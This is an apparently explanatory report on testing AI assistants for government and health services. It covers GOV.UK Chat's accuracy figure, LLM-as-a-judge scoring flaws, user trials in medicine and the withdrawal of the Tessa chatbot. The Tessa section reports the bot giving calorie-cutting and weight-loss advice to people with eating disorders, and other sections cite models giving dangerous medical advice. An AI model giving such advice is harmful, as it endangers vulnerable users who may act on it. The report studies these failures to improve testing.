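The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for GDS, publishes a record of how the assistant works. DSIT says staff marked accuracy and completeness by hand and produced estimates "for internal communication". Publishing those two scores would give people much more information than the 90% does.

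The six criteria do not include harm to the user. Reputational safety comes closest, but an answer that costs one pensioner £300 may never damage anyone's reputation. A false statement about a house worth hundreds of thousands of pounds could therefore count the same against the 90% as a forgotten link.

If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the questions that the assistant answered, the 88% answer rate also matters. Out of 1,000 in-scope questions, 792 would then get a fully accurate answer, 88 would get one that is not fully accurate, and 120 would get no answer. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because if the 90% comes from the 1,338 reviewed answers, chance alone would move it by less than two percentage points either way.

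An average over all topics can also hide a weak one. LITRG's own tests suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, which could be true even if overall accuracy is 90%. For example, if a quarter of questions are about tax and 75% of those answers are accurate, 95% accuracy on the other topics would give 90% overall. But LITRG cannot show that this is happening, because it describes its sample as much smaller than the government's and gives no score, and tax specialists may pick harder questions than the public does.

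Outside experts may also mark answers against a different standard. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that GOV.UK Chat draws on general guidance, not the technical manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. A marker at GDS would therefore pass an answer that accurately reproduces the guidance, but a tax adviser might fail it for missing a rule that appears only in a manual.

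In March 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that user testing and "independent evaluation" were used to judge the assistant's effectiveness (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The outside help that GDS describes came largely from other parts of government. Specialists in other departments assessed answers, and the government's AI Security Institute tested safety and resistance to misuse. Their work may have been rigorous, but outsiders cannot repeat it because the questions and model answers are not public.

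### Repeats, conversations and hidden questions

A model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so testers should ask each question several times. Where a wrong answer could be dangerous, one serious error in ten attempts should count as a failure, even if the average score is good. GDS lists reliability among its criteria, but its summary of the pilots gives no figure for how often answers changed.

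Testers also need to hold whole conversations, because earlier messages can make later answers worse. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guidance, tells users that clearing their chats before asking about something new will "make your answers more accurate". GDS marked 419 conversations from the website pilot, alongside 1,084 question-and-answer pairs.

A tester can work from a card that describes a person and their situation. For the clinic, the card might say that the patient takes 14 units of insulin, had a blood sugar reading of 62 on Tuesday and will mention the reading only if asked. The tester asks how to store insulin, then asks about the dose and objects to the answer. A second tester uses the same card but mentions the reading in the first message, to check that the assistant still takes it into account six messages later. Markers should grade every reply, because a patient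 may stop reading at any point and inject.

Cards like these can also show whether the assistant asks for missing facts. In the website pilot, some people got no answer because they had phrased their question ambiguously, so GDS added the ability to ask clarifying questions. But the pensioner in LITRG's test still got an immediate no. A question about other income would have fixed the problem. The test should also penalise needless questions, or developers could pass it with an assistant that asks everyone questions, whether or not it needs more facts.

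Some test questions must stay hidden from the developers. Suppose a team tests an assistant on 200 questions, finds 40 failures and writes an instruction to fix each one. The score on those questions may rise from 80% to nearly 100% while the score on new questions barely changes. GDS tries to avoid this by not making fixes for specific queries, since any improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. Testing on hidden questions would show whether this policy has worked.

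Somebody outside the development team should keep the hidden set and use it rarely. After a failed test, the keeper can tell the developers which kinds of question went wrong, but has to replace any questions they see. Publishing a test causes a similar problem, because future models may be trained on it. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) released three sets of questions about British government services and kept a fourth private.

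Expected answers also go out of date, so each one should have a date and a link to its source page. When the page changes, an expert will then know to revise the answer before the next test.

### Letting a model do the marking

Experts are slow and expensive, and developers want to test every small change. Most teams therefore have a second language model mark the answers, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the question, the assistant's answer, and either the expected answer or the source pages. It checks, for example, whether this reference material supports each statement in the assistant's answer. GDS uses judges to score precision (how much of an answer is correct), recall (how much of the expected content it includes), relevance and groundedness.

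Cheaper methods that only compare the wording of two answers are worse. *OpenGovCorpus*, an early version of the CitizenQuery work, found that these methods failed to flag answers that did not suit the person's circumstances.

GDS also uses its *govuk-chat-evaluation* software to test one component at a time on inputs with known correct outputs. If the heating payment answer fails, these tests can show whether the search missed the page about the £35,000 limit or the model had the page but didn't use it. These faults need different fixes, and a score for the final answer doesn't distinguish between them.

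Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. Suppose experts mark 1,000 answers and find 100 bad ones. The judge catches 40 of these and wrongly fails 40 good answers. It agrees with the experts on 900 answers, or 90%, but so would a judge that passed everything. The share of bad answers that the judge catches, here 40%, is a more useful measure.

That share should be worked out separately for each kind of error, because a false statement is there to be checked and a missing one is not. Imagine a judge that catches 90% of inventions but only 30% of omissions, and a new version of an assistant that invents less and omits more:

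| | Inventions | Omissions | Total errors | Errors the judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 40 | 100 | 66 |
| New version | 10 | 90 | 100 | 36 |

The judge's error count falls by almost half, although the actual number of errors has not changed. This is a realistic risk, because adding source documents and stricter instructions should reduce inventions more readily than omissions. GDS used both experts and automated tools to score accuracy. If the tools did much of the scoring and experts did not check how many omissions the tools missed, some of the rise to 90% could have arisen this way.

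An organisation can test for this weakness with little effort by taking 100 answers that experts have approved, deleting one vital exception from each and giving them to the judge. If the judge passes most of them, the organisation should not use it to measure completeness. Judges usually do better when they have a list of required elements and give a separate yes or no for each. Experts should also recheck a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, because any errors it missed will be among those answers.

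The choice of judge also matters because a model may favour answers that resemble its own. GDS's software can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, while GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude. Using a judge from a different company reduces this risk, though both models can still miss the same errors.

### A public test with an automated judge

CitizenQuery-UK, a test that Majithia and colleagues built at the Open Data Institute (ODI) with partners including NASA, shows the benefits and problems of writing tests automatically. They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write questions and expected answers for imaginary people of different ages, incomes and regions. They used posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, as a guide to how people phrase their questions. This produced 22,066 pairs of questions and answers, far more than a team of experts could write.

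Eleven models then answered from memory, without access to GOV.UK. A small Llama model split each answer into separate claims and checked each claim against the expected answer. Average scores ranged from 75 out of 100 for Kimi K2 to 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models declined to answer at most 1.6% of questions. Their answers contained 5 to 17 more claims than the expected answers.

Some errors would have wasted people's time or lost them money. According to the Open Data Institute, one model told a parent that they needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate. Another, Qwen3-32B, described a maternity grant as available in Scotland, where it is not. Qwen3-32B also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without requesting the charity's legal form, which determines the return it has to file.

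The scores themselves are a poor guide to omissions. The method works out three quantities:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains ten facts, one of them a vital exception. A model writes 20 claims, and the judge finds support for 18, all of which restate the other nine facts. Precision is 0.9. Recall is 18 ÷ 10, which the formula caps at 1. The answer scores 95 out of 100 even though it omits the exception. An answer that stated one true fact ten times would score 100. A sounder method is to look for each of the ten facts in the model's answer, which would show that the exception was missing.

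The results suggest that this flaw occurred in practice. Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers did. If an expected answer has ten facts, Claude's has about 27 claims, and the judge must have accepted at least about 20 of them to produce an average score of 87. Ten facts can hardly support 20 different claims, so the judge was probably counting repetitions or accepting claims that the expected answer did not contain.

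Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from various stages of the process by hand and found that the judge's verdicts agreed closely with human ones, but they give no figure. They also warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers, because the same Llama model was one of the 11 tested. That model, which gave the bad advice about the birth certificate, scored 84, above all four ChatGPT models, including GPT-5.2.

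The flaw in the formula casts doubt on the ODI's conclusion that models wrote less and became less accurate when given examples. Only five of the 11 models did both, while four others wrote more and scored higher. A longer answer reaches the cap on recall more easily, so the formula may have produced part of the link between length and score. That link therefore doesn't prove that short answers are less accurate.

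Another weakness is that a model, Qwen, wrote the expected answers. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, leaving nearly 22,000 unreviewed. If Qwen left an exception out of an expected answer, a model that included it would lose marks for an unsupported claim and score below a model that made the same omission.

CitizenQuery-UK can still help an organisation find weak topics and compare models cheaply. But it did not test GOV.UK Chat, and models working from memory have a harder task than an assistant that can look up the page. It therefore cannot confirm or refute GDS's 90% figure, or GDS's claim that GOV.UK Chat beats the widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

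### Is it more accurate than a person?

When GOV.UK Chat launched, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, made stronger claims about it than GDS had. According to *The model is not the service* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, he told *The Times* that the assistant had gone through exhaustive testing and was "much more accurate than the human context".

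*The Times* also reported some poor answers. Someone earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. The assistant reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. But eligibility ends when a person's expected adjusted net income, which can differ from salary, goes above £100,000. The conclusion may have been right, since the rise would bring their salary to exactly £100,000, but one more pound could have ended the family's entitlement. A marker who checked only the conclusion might have passed the answer.

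Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told the newspaper that the assistant gave misleading answers to tax questions, particularly about childcare. DSIT disputed this, saying the answers to Neidle's questions were appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. Both sides could have checked the answers against a list of required elements if one had been agreed in advance.

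The published tests do not support the minister's comparison, because none of them measured how accurate people are. In its record, DSIT states that there is "no comparable legacy process" and names GOV.UK's search and navigation as the alternatives. It reports that the assistant was faster and easier than browsing the site and comparable to using search, but these findings are about convenience. The minister could still be right. When US auditors visited tax offices, more than half of the answers they got from staff were wrong or incomplete, but British helplines may be better or worse.

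A fair comparison between the assistant and a helpline would use questions that both could answer. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the press release for the launch, suggests that GOV.UK Chat could handle up to half of callers' questions, so researchers could draw a random sample from those calls. Trained callers would put each question to both services in the same week, using the same card of personal facts and revealing a fact only when asked. Experts would mark written versions of the replies against one list of required elements, without knowing which came from a person.

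The comparison should cover the whole service, as Bearing & Course Advisory argues, and not only the words of the answer, because an adviser can also ask about other income, notice that a case is unusual or pass it to a specialist. A caller who gives up after 40 minutes on hold has received no answer, and that should count against the helpline. Researchers would need to report wrong answers, missing elements, refusals and grave errors separately for both services and for each main topic.

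Comparing the assistant's 90% with a helpline's ordinary quality scores would be much easier but could give the wrong result. Suppose staff receive equal numbers of easy and hard questions and get 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones right, averaging 85% overall. If the assistant takes over the easy questions and gets 90% right, the staff average drops to 75%. The assistant then looks far more accurate than the staff, even though the staff were better at the easy questions.

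## Testing with the people who will use it

An assistant can do well on test questions and still leave people no better informed. An expert marker knows what a good answer should contain and reads all of it, but a patient has to work out what to ask, mention the facts that matter, understand the reply and decide what to do. Something can go wrong at each of those steps. To find out whether the assistant helps, an organisation has to let ordinary people use it and then check their decisions.

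### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

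The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

When the models received the whole scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which it did a little under half the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, saying that "people struggle to get useful advice" from AI that has the medical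 knowledge.

These figures are from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) later fixed the labels on a chart but changed no results.

When people used the models, accuracy fell much less for choosing an action than for naming the condition, and the choice of action matters more to a patient. The study did not include a scripted assistant, so it cannot show that a symptom checker would have done better. Its participants played patients for £2.25 a time, and someone with real chest pain might type more or less than they did.

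### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues traced the relevant conditions from the models to the participants' final answers:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

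Much of the first drop came from people leaving out facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Some people also steered the model with narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

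The second, larger drop occurred when the right condition came up in the conversation but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The scoring accounts for part of this drop, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists. But a patient eventually has to narrow the possibilities down, and an expert who marked only the models' replies would have credited them with good advice that people did not use.

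### Simulated users and newer models

Recruiting people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this too, running each scenario ten times with each model. The simulated users did better than the real ones, choosing the best action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the best action or none did.

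The simulation did not even reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users scored ten points higher on choosing an action, real users scored only two to three points higher on average. For naming conditions, the scores of simulated and real users were unrelated. Most research on long conversations relies on simulated users, which is a reason for caution about its findings.

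Exam scores were no better at predicting how well users would do. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do any better. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with members of the public and 2026 models. Tests of newer models without users can't fill this gap, and their results depend on how the testers present the case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes 17 scenarios. One of them, a diabetic emergency, included full laboratory results in one version but only a home glucose reading in the versions written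 as a patient would write them.

A newer model might well reduce the first loss by asking better questions. It could reduce the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, but people would then be more exposed when that recommendation was wrong.

### A system that did better than doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%. Specialists or teams of doctors would usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, but the result is strong evidence that AI can reason well about illness.

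It is much weaker evidence about what happens when patients type for themselves. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the same project, explain how the test works:

1. The doctor or AI system reads a two- or three-sentence summary of the case.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, looks up the answers in the full case file.
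3. If the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case.
4. The doctor or system commits to a single diagnosis, and another model grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

This is more realistic than an exam question, because the system has to decide what to ask. But the gatekeeper is an ideal patient that has the whole history, interprets every question correctly and answers in clinical language. Few patients could type a summary like the one describing a man with a fever, respiratory failure, cloudy patches on his lung scans and a hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 56.9%.

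Doctors do much of their diagnostic work while questioning the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

The Microsoft test also ends with the system's diagnosis, so nobody has to understand it, choose between suggestions or act on it. The test therefore doesn't measure either of the losses found in the Oxford study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and a hospital study is to follow.

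### What trained users gain

People with medical training seem to get more out of a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases. Those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the LLM group and none of the other group got the diagnosis right. The students started from a prepared case, and they probably knew enough to recognise a good suggestion.

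In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answer 15 questions that women had asked health coaches. A panel of clinicians rated the answers higher for accuracy, completeness and safety when the workers had used ChatGPT. But everyone answered first without ChatGPT and then with it, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. Community health workers, who have the least training, improved the most overall. They were also the least likely to say they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, which could be a problem when it is wrong.

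The Kenyan trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is better evidence because it followed patients. It covered 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and found similar rates of treatment failure within 14 days, with or without the LLM. Independent reviewers saw no sign of a safety problem, and the researchers think any benefit is probably modest. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so even an excellent adviser had little room to lower the rate. The failure rates also don't show how often the LLM gave wrong advice or how often the officers overruled it.

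### How often people accept a wrong answer

Overreliance means acting on an assistant's answer with less checking than its actual error rate warrants. To measure it, researchers need cases where the assistant is wrong and a record of what each person thought before seeing the assistant's answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources from a RAG assistant called CORA, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

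The published counts also show what happened when CORA was wrong, which was in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | Decisions in which CORA was wrong | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Trained specialists therefore ended up with the right answer in only about a third of these decisions. They did so only when they already knew it, and they abandoned it in 17 of those 48 decisions. A patient asking about an unfamiliar illness is usually in the same position as the specialists in the other 44 decisions, who did not already know the answer. Physicians using CORA were also less accurate than CORA alone, which was right 87.5% of the time, because they rejected good advice more often than they caught bad advice.

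CORA made these errors naturally, so they are realistic but few. Researchers can get more by planting them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Ratings cannot replace this kind of measurement. The factory students who rated the language model as more dependable than the script had never checked the model's instructions.

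### Checking, warnings and citations

Few people seem to check what a chatbot tells them about their health. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people in May 2024, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users were somewhat cautious about acting on what chatbots told them. With only 63 users, the true rate of checking could be between about 11% and 30%, and habits may have changed since.

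The usual warning to users is a line saying that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of disclaimer with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 people. Four of the five groups read cards about particular risks. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained why LLMs make errors. Everyone then watched prepared conversations with a chatbot on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

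The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate amount, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But overall, they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the cards, while those who dislike thinking things through felt less confident. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, trust was highest in those who understood LLMs least.

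Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so we don't know whether the cards would have helped anyone spot a wrong answer. If a warning lowers trust in every answer equally, people may reject right answers along with wrong ones. For example, if an assistant is right 90% of the time and a warning makes people ignore a random fifth of its replies, then for every 100 replies they would, on average, avoid two wrong ones and lose 18 right ones. The experiment also made people spend at least five seconds on each card, and a line under a chat box will get far less attention.

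Showing how sure the assistant is may work better, because it can lead people to doubt the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stated uncertainty brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy or reduced overreliance. Explanations, by contrast, tended to make people rely on AI more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Stated uncertainty can help only if the assistant's confidence tracks its accuracy.

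CORA's citations helped physicians judge whether its answers were right, but also misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. In cases where CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 15 times out of 23 when they thought a source supported it, and 2 times out of 25 when they did not.

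The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. Chanda and colleagues also had the physicians rate every source, and a patient is unlikely to read sources so carefully. An organisation that relies on links for safety should therefore test how users respond to a wrong answer with a genuine, relevant link.

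### Designing a user trial

The insulin clinic could compare its old script with a new assistant as follows:

1. Staff turn real questions into cards like those the testers used, but in everyday words and with details that don't matter. One card might mention Tuesday night's low reading among notes about meals and sleep. Experts agree on the right decision for each card.
2. The clinic recruits people like its patients and assigns each of them at random to the old service or the new one.
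3. Participants use the service however they like. They can stop early, look elsewhere or phone the nurse line.
4. They write down what they would do tonight and how sure they are.
5. Someone who doesn't know which service they used marks the decision.

The main measure should be the share of people who make the correct decision, which in this case is to stay on 14 units and call the nurse. The clinic should also grade wrong decisions by severity, since calling the nurse needlessly is much less serious than injecting 16 units. It should record how many people made a dangerous choice and were sure it was right.

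Random assignment matters because different people choose different services. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed questionnaire with an LLM conversation. Both used the same software to assess symptoms, which helps isolate the effect of the interface. But the study looked back at existing users, so any difference in results could come from differences between the people who used each interface.

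The clinic should count technical failures too. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a model did not respond to them. That was reasonable in a study of advice, but a patient who gets no reply will see that the service has failed.

The clinic should plant an error in the assistant's advice for a few of the cards. Half of the participants with such a card get the normal assistant, and the other half get a version with a hidden instruction to leave out the rule about low readings. Staff then check the transcripts to confirm that the error appeared. If 60% of people with the altered version choose 16 units, compared with 15% of people with the normal one, the error changed the decision of about 45% of people. The clinic can also plant an equivalent error in the script, such as removing the same rule, to learn whether people are more sceptical of the script. The clinic must tell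 participants beforehand that some information may be wrong and give them the correct advice before they leave, particularly if they take insulin themselves.

Planted errors would make the assistant look worse than it is, so those results need separate treatment. If people decide correctly a% of the time after a right answer and b% of the time after a wrong one, and the assistant's real error rate is e, then:

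overall share of correct decisions = (1 − e) × a + e × b

With a = 85%, b = 25% and e = 8%, the estimate is about 80%. If an update cuts the error rate e to 3%, the estimate rises to about 83%, and the clinic doesn't need to repeat the trial as long as people still treat the answers the same way.

To detect an improvement from 60% to 70% in correct decisions, with the same error risks as in the earlier calculations, the clinic needs about 350 people for each service. It needs that many from every group whose results it wants to know separately. If 15% of patients have low literacy, a random sample would need about 2,350 people per service to include 350 of them, so recruiting that group deliberately would take far fewer people.

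An average can hide harm to such a group. If correct decisions rise from 60% to 70% among most patients but fall from 50% to 35% among the 15% with low literacy, the overall figure still rises by about six points. People whose first language is not English need separate results for the same reason. Online panels reach both groups poorly, and everyone in the Oxford study had to speak English. The clinic could recruit in its waiting room instead. It could also read the cards aloud or translate them, so that the test doesn't measure how well people read the cards, and let people type in whichever language they would use at home.

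If these results are good, a trial with real patients and no planted errors can follow. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes one with 179 physicians. The researchers randomly chose 117 of them, gave patients access to a medical chatbot for a random half of visits to those physicians, and took the outcomes from medical records. None of the other 62 physicians' patients were given the chatbot, so the researchers can check whether doctors who saw chatbot users also began to treat their other patients differently.

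## Launch, monitoring and responsibility for errors

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Researchers had already tested a scripted version in a six-month clinical trial. By May 2023 Tessa could also generate its own answers, and NEDA took it down that month because it was giving dieting advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders.

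### How Tessa changed after its trial

Researchers at several US universities built Tessa to coach people through a course on body image. All its replies were prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, says in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that they chose this design because AI was not ready for these users. A company called Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI to all its products, including Tessa, according to Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

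In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it said that she could lose one to two pounds a week and that she should eat at least 500 fewer calories a day than she burned. By Maxwell's account, NEDA first called her claims a lie in a post, which it deleted after she sent screenshots. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, got similar replies, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots.

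NEDA and its supplier, Cass, disagree about whether the charity approved the change. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, called it a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" and said that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce them.

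They also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws says this was prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says NEDA complained about a generated answer in early 2023, months before Maxwell's conversation, but Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, NEDA had already seen Tessa produce text that nobody had approved. A log of which software version produced each reply, and whether the words came from the script or the model, would have resolved much of this disagreement.

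### What needs testing again

Test results apply only to the version that was tested. Tessa's trial provided good evidence about the script but none about the question-and-answer feature. An organisation therefore needs a list of changes that require new tests, and a named person who must approve each change before users see it.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
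| New model | Any answer could get worse, including ones that used to be right | The full set of hidden questions, whole conversations and the most dangerous cases |
| New system prompt | A request for shorter or warmer replies could remove exceptions or make the model agree too readily | Completeness, and replies to users who object |
| New documents or search method | The search could return an old rule, or a rule without its exceptions | Every question that depends on the changed pages, and a sample of the rest |
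| New safety filter | It could block harmless questions or let dangerous ones through | Refusals, hostile questions and emergencies |
| New ability, such as filling in forms | A mistake could take effect before anyone reads it | A new trial with users |

An update can improve the overall score and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong and the new one gets 45 wrong. The new version may have fixed 35 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Experts should read all 30, because one dangerous dose among them could matter more than the 35 fixes.

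Testers can't run every test after every edit. For small edits, they can run automated tests and have experts check the answers that changed. But small edits can add up to a large one, so the organisation should also schedule a full test at fixed intervals.

If another company hosts the model, the organisation should ask for a fixed version that changes only on a known date. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only delays the next round of testing. An organisation that has budgeted for testing only before launch will then have to run an untested model or stop using a model.

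### Releasing in stages

Even a well-tested assistant will meet questions that its testers did not foresee. The safest first step is to send the new assistant a copy of each real question while users continue to see only the old one's replies, so nobody can act on a bad answer from the new assistant. Experts then compare the two sets of replies.

When the new model runs unseen alongside the old assistant, comparing their replies is fair only for opening messages, because a user's second message responds to the old assistant's first reply. Many messages will also be short keywords, because users are typing to a script. If an outside company runs the new model, the organisation needs a lawful basis for sending it users' messages.

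The next step is to give the new assistant to a small, randomly chosen share of users, perhaps 1%. Each person should stay with the same assistant throughout, or nobody will be able to tell which one led to a bad decision.

Releasing the assistant to a few users at first limits the harm an error can do before somebody finds it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day, the new assistant makes one grave error per 1,000 answers, and experts can read 100 answers a day. If 1% of users have the assistant, it gives 100 answers a day and the experts read them all. They will find a grave error after about ten days, on average, and about one person will have received such an error by then. If all users have it, the experts will still take about ten days to find a grave error, but they read only one answer in 100, so about 100 people will have received one.

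After 30 days at the 1% stage, the experts will have read 3,000 answers. If none contains a grave error, the rule of three gives some assurance that the rate of grave errors is below one in 1,000, as long as the experts miss nothing and the questions come from many different people. The organisation can then expand access to 5% of users, then 25%, and finally everyone. Staff can read every answer only during the 1% stage, which is a reason not to rush it.

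Before launch, the organisation should write down what would make it stop the release, as it did with its error limits before the work began. One grave error should be enough to pause the release until someone finds the cause.

Less serious errors need a numerical limit, based on the error rate the organisation has already decided to accept. If that rate is 2% and experts review 500 answers a week, they can expect about ten errors. If they pause the release whenever they find 16 or more in a week, an assistant with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance of being paused unnecessarily in any week, while one with a 4% error rate has about an 85% chance of being paused.

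A 5% weekly risk of pausing an assistant that is at the permitted error rate grows to about 40% over ten weeks (1 − 0.95^10). Raising the limit from 16 errors a week to 20 reduces the ten-week risk to about 3%, but an assistant with twice the permitted rate would then trigger the pause in only a little over half of weeks. An organisation could use both limits, investigating at 16 errors and pausing at 20.

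### Finding errors that nobody reports

A consultant on eating disorders, the head of a charity and a psychologist exposed Tessa's advice. Maxwell said the advice "might sound benign to the general listener". An ordinary user may have received the same tips, believed them and had no reason to complain. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe, and experts need to read conversations that nobody has complained about.

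A random sample can miss serious errors on a dangerous topic. For example, a health service might have 50,000 conversations a month, including 1,000 about doses, with serious errors in 10% of the dose conversations and 0.8% of the others. A random sample of 300 would contain about six dose conversations, and there is a 53% chance that none of the six would have a serious error. If experts instead read 150 dose conversations and 150 others, they should find about 15 serious errors in the dose conversations.

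Staff need to score the two samples separately, as with the two sets of test questions. To estimate the error rate for the whole service, they must weight each group by its real share, which gives about 1%. Pooling the samples without weighting would give about 5%.

Staff need to know about some errors before a monthly review. Software can send an alert when a conversation mentions a serious subject, such as suicide, chest pain or a final deadline. It should check the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. Maxwell's question contained nothing alarming, but a filter that looked for calorie targets in Tessa's replies would have caught the advice that followed.

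Alerts also create work for staff. Suppose 20 of a service's 10,000 daily conversations need urgent attention. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will send about 118 alerts a day, of which 18 are genuine. With about five in six alerts false, staff may start to skim them. The organisation should check how quickly staff respond and how often they dismiss a genuine alert.

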